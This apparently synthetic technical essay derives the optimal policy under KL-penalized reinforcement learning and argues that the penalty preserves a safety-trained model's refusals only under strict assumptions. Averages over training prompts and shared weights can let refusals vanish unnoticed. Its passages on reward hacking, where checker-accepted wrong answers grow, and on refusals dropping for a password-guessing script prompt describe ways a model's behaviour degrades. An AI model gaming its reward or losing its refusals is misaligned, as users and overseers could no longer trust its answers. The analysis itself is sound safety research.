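# Why a KL penalty promises to preserve a language model's safety training, and how shared weights break the promise

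## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and a safety-trained reference

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trains an existing language model on a new task, such as solving mathematics problems, while limiting how far its output probabilities move from those of a frozen copy of the original model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers usually apply the method late in training, when the model already writes fluently, follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, such as for help making a bomb. They want the extra training to improve the model at the task without changing its other behavior.

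### Policies, rewards and refusals

A language model receives a text, the prompt, and produces an answer one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one according to these probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers for each prompt. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) treats this distribution as a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions; here the action is the answer. The policy is usually written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The same weights produce the answers to all prompts.

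Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the model gives higher probability to example answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates several answers of its own, a reward function scores each one, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less probable. In *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook on training language models from human feedback, Lambert distinguishes the two methods by the source of the text, which is a fixed dataset in supervised fine-tuning and the model itself in reinforcement learning. Because reinforcement learning needs no example answers, a developer who cannot write good ones can still use it if there is a way to tell good answers from bad ones.

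The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network that learns from people's comparisons to predict which answer they would prefer. In mathematics and programming, an ordinary program can compute the reward instead. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for this kind of training. Suppose the prompt asks how many eggs seven boxes of twelve hold. The policy writes out some reasoning and a result, and the program extracts the last number and compares it with 84. In *Tulu 3*, a match gets a reward of 10 and anything else gets 0. Muddled reasoning that happens to end in 84 therefore gets the same reward as a textbook solution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, warns that verifiable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of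 quality.

Models trained only to predict text tend to reproduce its undesirable features, which include offensiveness, harmfulness and dishonesty (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*). Developers counter this with safety training, which comes before the reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They fine-tune the model on written examples of refusals, on rewards that favor harmless answers, or on both. This changes the distribution of answers. Given a request for instructions to make a nerve agent, a safety-trained model puts nearly all its probability on answers that decline. The small remaining probability is why a persistent user who samples many answers sometimes gets one that complies.

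When capability training begins, the developer freezes a copy of the safety-trained model as the reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy starts out identical to the reference and changes as training proceeds.

### KL divergence

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of answers, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under $P$ to its probability under the other distribution, with each answer weighted by its probability under $P$. It is zero if the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

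The KL divergence depends on the order of its two distributions. Suppose a harmful prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference refuses with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01. The table gives the divergence in both directions for four possible policies.

| Policy refuses / complies | KL(policy ‖ reference) | KL(reference ‖ policy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
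| 1 / 0 | 0.01 | infinite |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| 0 / 1 | 4.61 | infinite |

The penalty in reinforcement learning uses the middle column, the reverse KL, with the policy first and the reference second. As Lambert explains, it becomes large when the new model puts substantial probability on answers to which the reference gave little. The smaller the reference's probability for such an answer, the larger the KL. If the reference complied once in a million times, a policy that always complied would have a KL of 13.8 nats. Abandoning an answer adds much less, and a policy that stops complying altogether has a KL of only 0.01 nats. This direction is favorable for preserving refusals because it penalizes a move toward compliance more heavily than a move away from it.

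A real prompt has too many possible answers to sum over, so training code estimates the KL divergence by sampling answers from the policy, computing the probability of each under both the policy and the reference, and averaging the log ratios.

### The objective

Capability training with a KL penalty looks for the weights that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

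The objective averages a score over the training prompts. The score for each prompt is the average reward of the policy's answers minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the policy from the reference on that prompt. Korbak and colleagues describe the coefficient $\beta$ as setting how much reward it takes to justify a given departure from the original model.

Suppose the reference solves a certain problem 20 percent of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. Suppose also that training could raise the success rate to 80 percent without changing the relative probabilities among the correct answers or among the incorrect ones. Expected reward would then rise by 0.6, and the KL divergence would be 0.83 nats. With beta at 0.5, the penalty is 0.42, so the change is a net gain. With beta at 1, the penalty exceeds the increase in reward, though a smaller step would still bring a net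 gain. For a single prompt, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty has a simple closed formula.

In some of their runs, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target divergence instead of fixing beta. A controller raised beta when the policy had moved too far from the reference and lowered it when the policy had moved too little. For one task the target was 10 nats. A policy reaches that divergence if it always gives one answer to which the reference assigned a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so this target leaves the policy plenty of room to change, even on the prompts where the penalty applies.

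The penalty applies only to prompts in the training set $D$, because the outer average in the formula runs only over those prompts. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes training of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained chat model from Meta, using the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. The objective contains a reward and a divergence for each of those problems, but neither for a request for nerve-agent instructions. A policy that matched the reference exactly on all 7,500 problems and complied with every harmful request would have a penalty of zero. The formula doesn't rule out such a policy, and whether training on mathematics could produce one depends on the neural network and its weights.

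Shah and colleagues also found that the code often optimizes something other than this formula. They compared two common estimators of the KL divergence, each either subtracted from the reward or added to the loss as a separate term. Only the plain log ratio subtracted from the reward gave updates that were correct on average. The same log ratio placed in the loss gave a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty did not systematically pull the model toward the reference. The arrangement in the most popular algorithm, described below, trained stably but with a biased gradient. A guarantee derived from the formula therefore applies to an idealized run, and actual runs may fall short of it even before we consider harmful prompts.

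### Where the penalty came from

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty predates chatbots trained to refuse requests. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used it to improve a network that composed melodies. They first trained the network to predict the next note in existing tunes, then applied reinforcement learning with rewards based on rules of music theory. To stop the rewards from overwriting what the network had learned from real tunes, they penalized its KL divergence from a fixed copy of the pretrained network. They did the same with a network that generated drug-like molecules. The method came from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward while staying near a prior policy.

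Three years later, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the approach to dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained chatbots on recorded conversations between people and more than 40 earlier dialogue models, with rewards for signs of a good conversation, such as positive sentiment and length. The penalty favored wording that was realistic according to the pretrained model, and it countered dialogue systems' known tendency to collapse into endlessly repeating a few dull replies.

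In the same year, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the penalty to GPT-2 in an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their reward came from a model trained on people's choices among four candidate texts. They wrote that the penalty encourages variety, keeps the policy among the kinds of text on which the reward model's scores are valid, and, in their story-continuation tasks, keeps the text coherent and on topic. Their appendix contains samples from a run without the penalty, in which the reward was a classifier's estimate of how positive the text sounded. The policy continued every story opening with "! These These These sound flowed instantly" and similar text, which the classifier rated 99.97 percent positive.

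An accident in that project shows that a model can stay fluent while its output becomes unsafe. A bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model optimized for the worst possible ratings while the penalty still held it to natural language. The labelers had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and by the time the researchers woke up, the model was producing only such text, in good English, whatever the prompt. This case is extreme because the reward pushed directly toward bad content, which a mathematics checker does not do. Still, Ziegler and colleagues had added the penalty to keep the text natural, which it did, and had not designed it to keep the output decent.

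*DeepSeekMath* (2024) brought the penalty into training for mathematical reasoning with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy answers the same question many times, each answer's score depends on how its reward compares with the group's average, and the KL term goes directly into the loss. *DeepSeekMath* still used trained reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) then used GRPO to train a reasoning model, largely on problems with checkable answers. According to its appendix, the policy can diverge significantly from the initial reference over thousands of training steps. In one variant, *DeepSeekMath* also replaced the reference with the current policy at the start of each round. The penalty then limits only how far the policy moves within a round, and small movements can add up over many rounds to a large distance from the safety-trained model.

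Many newer recipes have no penalty. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his textbook, developers of reasoning models often dropped it to speed up learning, and by 2026 it was disappearing from the training of tool-using agents as well. He names GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3. *AgentMath* (2025) omits it to help the model explore. Lambert and his co-workers tested a small penalty in their own recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set beta to zero. Verifiable rewards weaken one of the original motives for the penalty, since a checker is harder to fool than a reward model, but they do not remove it. In *Tulu 3*, which kept the penalty, runs with a smaller beta moved further from the starting model, and runs that moved further tended to have lower average scores over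 all evaluations, even as their rewards on the training tasks went up.

This early work didn't introduce the penalty to protect refusals, since neither the melody network of 2016 nor the GPT-2 of 2019 had been trained to refuse requests. *Sequence Tutor* used it to preserve earlier learning in general, and that is still one of its purposes. Shah and colleagues list forgetting what the base model knew among the problems the penalty mitigates, along with drift in the language and over-optimization of the reward. Refusing harmful requests is also something a model learned earlier and might forget, so people later hoped that penalizing departures from a safe reference would preserve safety while the model learned to solve equations. But the penalty holds the policy near the reference on mathematics prompts, which leaves the question of whether staying close there keeps the model safe on harmful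 prompts.

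## The optimal answer distribution for each prompt, and the argument that safety survives

The argument that a KL penalty keeps a model safe starts from an exact solution of the training objective. The solution assumes a tabular policy, which works like a table with one row of answer probabilities for each prompt. Training can adjust each row without changing the others, so maximizing the average score over the training prompts means maximizing each prompt's score separately, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows in a short proof. Language models aren't tabular, but the tabular case is the one with an exact solution.

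### Solving the objective for one prompt

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The score of a policy $\pi$ on that prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Both sums weight each answer by $\pi(y)$, so they combine into one. Taking $\beta$ outside and writing $r(y)/\beta$ as the logarithm of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}.$$

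The numerator is the reference's probability for an answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. These products generally don't add up to 1, so they are not yet a probability distribution. Dividing each by their sum turns them into one:

$$Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The sum $Z$ is the normalizer. It is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference's answers, and it depends on the reference, the reward and beta, but not on the policy in training. Replacing the numerator with $Z\,\pi^*(y)$ and moving $\log Z$ out of the sum leaves

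$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) writes out the derivation line by line in this form. Since $\beta \log Z$ is a constant and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only at $\pi = \pi^*$, $\pi^*$ is the one best policy and its score is $\beta \log Z$. The proof needs no calculus. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) likewise derives the result from the fact that KL divergence cannot be negative. The divergence in the last formula is measured from the optimum $\pi^*$, whereas the penalty in the objective is measured from the reference.

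*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same optimum with calculus, which adds some intuition. At the optimum, the quantity

$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

has the same value for every answer. The logarithm measures how far training has raised the answer's probability above the reference's, and beta converts that into units of reward. If one answer had a higher value than another, the policy could gain by moving a little probability toward it. At the optimum no such move is left.

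The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) found the same form in control theory. According to Dymetman, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

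### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and only B is correct. If beta is 0.5, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by $e^2$, about 7.39.

| Answer | Reference | Reward | Reference × $e^{r/\beta}$ | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 1.48 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The fourth column sums to $Z = 2.28$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the last column. The wrong answers, A and C, both lose probability, but A is still exactly seven times as likely as C before rounding, because they receive the same reward.

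The optimum scores 0.41. A policy that stays at the reference scores 0.20, and one that always answers B scores 0.195 because its penalty slightly exceeds its extra reward. The earlier policy that went from 20 to 80 percent correct scores 0.38 at this beta, so it goes slightly past the optimum. With beta at 1, the optimal policy is correct only 40 percent of the time.

Rejection sampling produces exactly the same optimal distribution without any training. It draws an answer from the reference and always keeps B, but keeps A or C only with probability $e^{-2}$, about 0.14. After a rejection, it draws again. Hwang and colleagues build on a related idea for agents whose weights they cannot access. They sample several courses of action from the frozen model and tend to drop those that a separately trained value function rates as unpromising.

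For any reward of 0 or 1, only the reference's success rate $p$ and beta determine how often the optimum succeeds. *Beyond the Last Loop* (2026), which uses a teacher model as the reference, gives the success rate as

$$q = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

The optimal distribution multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, so it approaches the reference distribution as $\beta$ becomes very large. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the relative probabilities within the correct answers and within the incorrect answers stay the same, and only the split of probability between the two groups changes. This also holds if the penalty uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, though the best split is then slightly different.

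This preserves bad behavior as well as good when both get the same reward. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) call a wrong answer a hack if the checker accepts it. Suppose the checker accepts 20 percent of the reference model's answers and a quarter of those are hacks. At the optimum for beta 0.5, hacks are still a quarter of the accepted answers, but their share of all answers rises from 5 to 16 percent. Actual training can do worse than this. Moya and colleagues analyzed training without a KL penalty and found that hacks can also become a larger share of accepted answers, because an update that favors correct answers over rejected ones may favor hacks even more.

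### Flat reward and the retention argument

Now give all three answers in the example a reward of 1. The weights become 5.17, 1.48 and 0.74, their sum is 7.39, and dividing by it returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. For any constant reward $c$,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{c/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{c/\beta}} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

since the factor $e^{c/\beta}$ appears in both numerator and denominator and cancels. One can also see this without the formula. If every answer earns the same reward, the policy's expected reward is $c$ whatever it does, and only the penalty is left to optimize. The penalty is smallest at the reference. Neither the size of the constant nor the size of beta matters, as long as beta is positive.

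If a model is asked for nerve-agent instructions, a mathematics checker would presumably give a refusal and a recipe the same reward, zero. That suggests a general reason to expect safety training to survive capability training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the wish "to preserve desirable behaviors during fine-tuning" among the usual reasons for a KL penalty, and the closed form of the optimal answer distribution seems to guarantee that these behaviors are preserved. The argument for this has four premises.

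1. Harmful prompts are in the objective. The average that training maximizes includes a reward and a KL divergence for each of them.
2. The reward on harmful prompts is flat, so every answer to a given harmful prompt earns the same.
3. The penalty is active. Beta is positive, and the reference is the safety-trained model.
4. Training reaches the optimum for each prompt separately.

Therefore, on every harmful prompt, the trained policy gives each answer the same probability as the reference policy does. If the reference policy refuses 99 percent of the time, the trained policy does too.

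The conclusion follows from the four premises, and the argument needs all of them. If the objective contains no harmful prompts, the formula gives no optimum for them. If the reward favors some answers to a harmful prompt, the optimum shifts toward those answers. If beta is zero, every policy scores equally well on a flat prompt, so the reference is only one of infinitely many optima. If training does not reach the optimum, the formula does not describe the released model.

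### The theorems of Cho and colleagues

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of this kind for RLVR in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They model the policy as first picking a token path, a pattern that its answer will follow, from a finite set, and then writing the tokens along that path. They assume that for a given prompt each path $r$ has a fixed probability of success, $g(r)$, and a fixed probability of producing a safe answer, $s(r)$. Training can therefore change how often the policy takes each path, but not $g(r)$ or $s(r)$. In support, they cite earlier studies in which the pattern of tokens largely determined success.

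Their first theorem gives the optimal distribution over paths:

$$p^*(r) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r)\,e^{g(r)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

This is the closed form above, with paths in place of answers and the probability of success in place of the reward, and the same rearrangement proves it. The KL divergence is over paths only, so the result applies to training that leaves the choice of words within each path unchanged.

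The second theorem concerns safety drift, by which Cho and colleagues mean the change in the probability of a safe answer. Write $w(r)$ for the factor $e^{g(r)/\beta}$. The safety rate at the optimum is the reference's average of $s \cdot w$ divided by its average of $w$. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. This gives

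$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}.$$

Cho and colleagues take absolute values on both sides and present the result as an upper bound, but their proof establishes the equality, which gives both the exact size of the drift and its direction. Training makes the policy safer on a prompt if the paths that succeed tend to be the safer ones, and less safe if they tend to be the riskier ones.

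When the reward is 0 or 1 on whole answers, the change in the safety rate simplifies to the gain in the success rate, $q - p$, times the difference between the reference's safety rate on correct answers and its safety rate on incorrect ones. On an ordinary algebra problem, nearly all answers are harmless whether they are right or wrong, so this difference is about zero, and so is the change in the safety rate.

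The drop in safe answers can be large on a programming prompt with a harmful use. Suppose the prompt asks for a script that tries passwords on a login page, and the reward is 1 if the script passes its tests and 0 otherwise. The reference refuses 30 percent of the time, writes a working script 10 percent of the time and writes a broken one 60 percent of the time. If only refusals count as safe, none of the correct answers are safe, and a third of the incorrect ones are. At the exact optimum with beta at 0.5, the success rate rises from 10 to 45 percent and the refusal rate falls from 30 to 18 percent. Refusals fall even though the penalty is fully active, because the reward is not the same for every answer to this prompt.

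Next, Cho and colleagues assume that success and safety are statistically independent across the reference's paths. The covariance is then zero, so the safety rate at the optimum equals the reference's, a result they call safety invariance. The proof needs only zero covariance, which is a weaker condition than independence. The simplest way to achieve independence is a flat reward, since a constant is independent of everything. Cho and colleagues give the example of a reward that is zero outside the targeted tasks.

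Invariance preserves whatever safety the reference has. In their setup, the reference is usually the model that training starts from, and several of the models they tested started as pretrained models without safety training. For such a model, the theorem implies that training also leaves its readiness to answer harmful requests unchanged.

### How much the worst-case bound rules out

For prompts on which success and safety are not independent, Cho and colleagues offer a bound:

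$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, also measures how far two distributions differ. It is the average of $(r - 1)^2$ over the reference's paths, where $r$ is the ratio of the optimum's probability for a path to the reference's. The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality because a safety probability is at most 1. Cho and colleagues write that drift therefore stays explicitly bounded even in unfavorable cases, "offering theoretical robustness".

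The bound is useful only if it is below 1, because a safety rate lies between 0 and 1 and so can never change by more than 1. The size of the bound depends on beta. Cho and colleagues report coefficients of 0.0001 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.001 for one with 32 billion. At face value, the larger coefficient gives $e^{1/\beta} = e^{1000}$, a number with 435 digits. By that formula, the optimum answers correctly essentially every time, even if the reference almost never did. So the relevant case is the limit as beta approaches zero.

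Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the limit as beta approaches zero for rewards of 0 or 1. The optimal policy approaches the reference conditioned on success. The probability of each incorrect answer falls to zero, and the probability of each correct answer is divided by the reference's success rate. In one of his examples, the reference gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18 and two incorrect answers 0.25 each. The correct answers total 0.5, so their probabilities double to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 in the limit. Among all policies that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference. When beta is exactly zero, all such policies tie, including one that always repeats a single correct answer.

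In the limit, the ratio of new to old probability is $1/p$ for every correct answer. The KL divergence from the reference is therefore $\log(1/p)$, and the chi-squared divergence is $1/p - 1$. For a reference that succeeds 10 percent of the time, the KL is 2.3 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 9. The bound on the change in the safety rate is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which is 3, or 300 percentage points. A rate can't change by more than 100 points, so the bound gives no guarantee here.

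| Reference's success rate | KL of the limit from the reference | Bound of Cho and colleagues | Largest change actually possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 9.95 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The bound falls below 1 only if the reference already solves the problem more than half the time, when training has the least to add. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality slightly more carefully would halve the bound, but a bound of 1.5 would still not constrain the safety rate. The last column follows from the simplified drift formula. The safety rate cannot change by more than the success rate increases, and it changes by that much if every correct answer is unsafe and every incorrect one is safe. If the reference succeeds 10 percent of the time, the safety rate could then fall from 90 percent to zero in the limit. No bound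 that depends only on success rates can rule this out.

A larger beta tightens the bound but limits how much the policy can learn. If the reference policy solves a problem 10 percent of the time, the bound stays under 1 only when beta is above about 0.56, and then even the optimal policy solves the problem less than 40 percent of the time.

When every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, the optimal distribution equals the reference, so the chi-squared divergence is zero and the bound is exact. The bound therefore adds nothing to the invariance result for harmful prompts that earn no reward. It matters only for prompts where the reward is connected with safety, and there it is usually too loose to help.

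### What the theory assumes and what it proves

| Step of the retention argument | Status in the theory of Cho and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompts are in the objective | An assumption: the proof solves the objective for prompts from the training distribution |
| Reward on them is flat | An assumption in a weaker form: success and safety are independent |
| The penalty is active | Part of the objective: beta is a divisor in the formula and must be positive |
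| Training reaches the optimum for each prompt | An assumption: the set of possible policies contains the optimum, and the trained policy is that optimum |
| Safety on harmful prompts is unchanged | A consequence that they prove from the assumptions |

The mathematics is sound, but how useful the theory is for a real model depends on its assumptions. The requirement that the reward be flat becomes very strict when beta is small. Suppose the reference model complies with a harmful prompt 1 percent of the time, and the reward favors compliance over refusal by 0.001, a tenth of a percent of the value of a correct answer. With beta at 0.0001, that difference multiplies the odds of compliance by $e^{10}$, and the optimal policy complies 99.6 percent of the time.

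A small beta also weakens the pull toward the reference where the reward really is flat. The optimum stays at the reference for any positive beta, but the penalty for moving away is beta times the KL divergence. A policy that always complied with that harmful prompt would have a KL of 4.61 nats and, with beta at 0.0001, a penalty of 0.00046. If training gave all prompts equal weight, losing every refusal on a thousand such prompts would lower the objective by 0.46, less than the reward for one more solved mathematics problem. An ideal optimizer would still keep the refusals, but so small a penalty does little to preserve them in an actual run, with its limited number of noisy updates and the biased gradients that Shah and colleagues found.

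The assumption that the possible policies include the optimum is also doubtful. Korbak and colleagues caution that a language model may be unable to represent the optimum. The training target is then the representable policy with the smallest KL divergence to the optimum, which may not resemble the optimum in other ways. Dymetman illustrates this with his five-answer example. One candidate is correct 93 percent of the time and keeps the correct answers in the reference's proportions. Another is correct 98 percent of the time but puts 0.88 of its probability on a single answer. The probability that the first candidate gives to any set of answers is within 0.07 of the limiting optimum's, while the second candidate's can differ by as much as 0.54. Yet the second candidate scores higher on the objective whenever beta is below about 0.064, because its five extra percentage points of accuracy outweigh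 its larger penalty. In a model that uses the same weights for every prompt, such compromises can also involve the answers to other prompts.

The argument also depends on which prompts the objective contains. Cho and colleagues treat harmful requests as outside the targeted tasks, so those requests earn zero reward. Zero reward keeps the optimum at the reference only if the objective also includes the KL penalty on those prompts, but their training runs used only mathematics problems.

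## Prompts with flat reward and prompts missing from training

A harmful request that appears in training but earns no reward is easy to confuse with one that never appears, because in both cases the reward doesn't push the policy in any direction. The KL penalty acts only on prompts in the training set, so it applies to the first request but not the second.

### Zero reward and no term in the objective

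Suppose a developer adds the nerve-agent request to a set of mathematics problems, and the checking program gives every answer to that request a reward of zero. The policy's score on that prompt then depends only on the KL penalty, so any move away from the reference model's distribution of answers lowers the score.

The table shows this for a beta of 0.1 and a reference that complies 1 percent of the time. The last column is the pull back toward the reference, measured as how fast the score rises as the policy lowers its log-odds of complying. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of complying to the probability of refusing.

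| Policy complies | KL from the reference | Penalty | Pull toward the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 99.9% | 4.59 | 0.46 | 0.001 |

The penalty's pull strengthens as the policy drifts, but almost disappears once the policy complies nearly every time, because a change in the log-odds then hardly changes the probabilities. The penalty is therefore better at stopping drift early than at undoing it later.

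If the developer leaves the request out, the KL divergences in the second column stay the same, but the penalty and the pull are zero in every row. To see why, write $w(x)$ for the share of training prompts that are copies of prompt $x$. The objective is

$$F(\pi) = \sum_x w(x)\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

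A prompt outside the training set has $w(x) = 0$, so the policy's behavior on it doesn't affect $F$. The optimum is therefore a family of policies that agree on the training prompts and may do anything elsewhere.

For a tabular policy, any positive share of the training set, however small, is enough to determine a prompt's optimal distribution. Each prompt's score has its own maximum, and multiplying the score by a positive number doesn't move that maximum. Under flat reward, a harmful prompt that makes up a billionth of the training set therefore has the reference as its unique optimum, while every distribution is optimal for a prompt with a share of zero. The closed formula for the optimal distribution doesn't show this difference because it doesn't include the prompt's share, $w(x)$.

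A tabular policy would also keep its refusals on prompts outside training, but for a different reason. It starts as a copy of the reference, and no update changes those rows of the table. Suppose a developer instead starts from a checkpoint that has lost its refusals and uses the original safety-trained model as the reference. The penalty brings refusals back on harmful training prompts with flat reward, but the policy stays as unsafe as it started on harmful prompts outside training. Refusals on prompts outside training depend entirely on the starting point and on separate parameters for each prompt, which a language model doesn't have.

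Cho and colleagues tested safety on five collections of harmful prompts. Their theorems don't cover these prompts, because the training runs used only mathematics problems. They also compared two training algorithms, found only a slight difference in harmfulness, and took this as support for the theory, in which every algorithm that reaches the optimum preserves safety. But a policy can be optimal on the training prompts and have any harmfulness score on other prompts, so if the scores barely changed, something other than optimality kept them stable.

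The training process itself may determine which of the many tied policies the model ends up with. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found in *RL's Razor* that, among the many solutions to a new task, reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples tends toward those with a small KL divergence from the starting model. This is encouraging for preserving old behavior. However, they measured the divergence on the new task, and two policies that are equally close to the reference on mathematics can still treat harmful requests differently.

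### What an average over prompts can hide

Including harmful prompts in training makes the reference the unique optimum on them in theory, but how strongly the penalty holds the policy there depends on their share of the training prompts. Suppose they make up 0.1 percent of training and the policy has moved 5 nats from the reference on each of them, as it would if it always complied where the reference complied about once in 148 times. Those prompts then add 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 nats to the average KL. With beta at 0.1, the penalty is 0.0005 in units of reward, which the policy can offset by raising its success rate on the other prompts by 0.05 percentage points.

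A complete loss of refusals barely changes the average KL. If the KL on the other prompts is 2 nats, the average rises from 1.998 to 2.003. Lambert notes that practitioners watch the KL curve during training, and that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. The sample code in his lecture estimates the KL from the policy's answers to the training inputs, so the curve can look normal even if the model has stopped refusing. A controller that adjusts beta to hold the average at a target, as in some of the runs of Ziegler and colleagues, can also fail to prevent this loss, because it responds only to the average.

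*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) contains an early example of reasoning from such an average. It reports that the reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence. The researchers took this as a sign that most of the training involved only small changes to the policy. The KL was computed on samples drawn during training, so the conclusion applies to the kinds of prompt in the training set. They also checked held-out prompts, including some from attempts to provoke harmful answers, but on those they measured the reward rather than the KL.

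Because KL divergence is never negative, a low average limits how many prompts can have a high divergence. If the average is 0.5 nats, at most a tenth of the training prompts can have a divergence of 5 nats or more from the reference. This limit helps preserve behavior that the model shows on most prompts, such as writing grammatical sentences, but it doesn't protect refusals if only a thousandth of the prompts are harmful, because all of the harmful prompts could be in that tenth.

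Sampling noise makes the problem worse. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report on a large open model from NVIDIA, gives a batch size of 8,192 with 16 answers per sample. If the batch size counts prompts, a 0.1 percent share of harmful prompts comes to about eight prompts and 131 answers per update. A policy that complies as often as the reference in the table above would produce one or two compliant answers among them. The estimate of how far the policy has drifted toward compliance would therefore rest on a few samples at first, though it would improve as compliance became common.

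*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that average KL constraints may fail to prevent harmful changes on adversarial or rare inputs, or on inputs unlike those in training. It cites *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), but that survey doesn't contain the claim. The survey mentions the KL penalty as a guard against nonsensical text and as the basis of the Bayesian interpretation, but doesn't discuss what an average limit can miss. The nearest passage observes that reinforcement learning from human feedback seems to improve average performance, while its effect on worst-case behavior is unclear. Another warns that a policy can perform badly after deployment even if every reward in training was correct. Both passages are compatible with the claim,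 but the arithmetic of averages supports it better.

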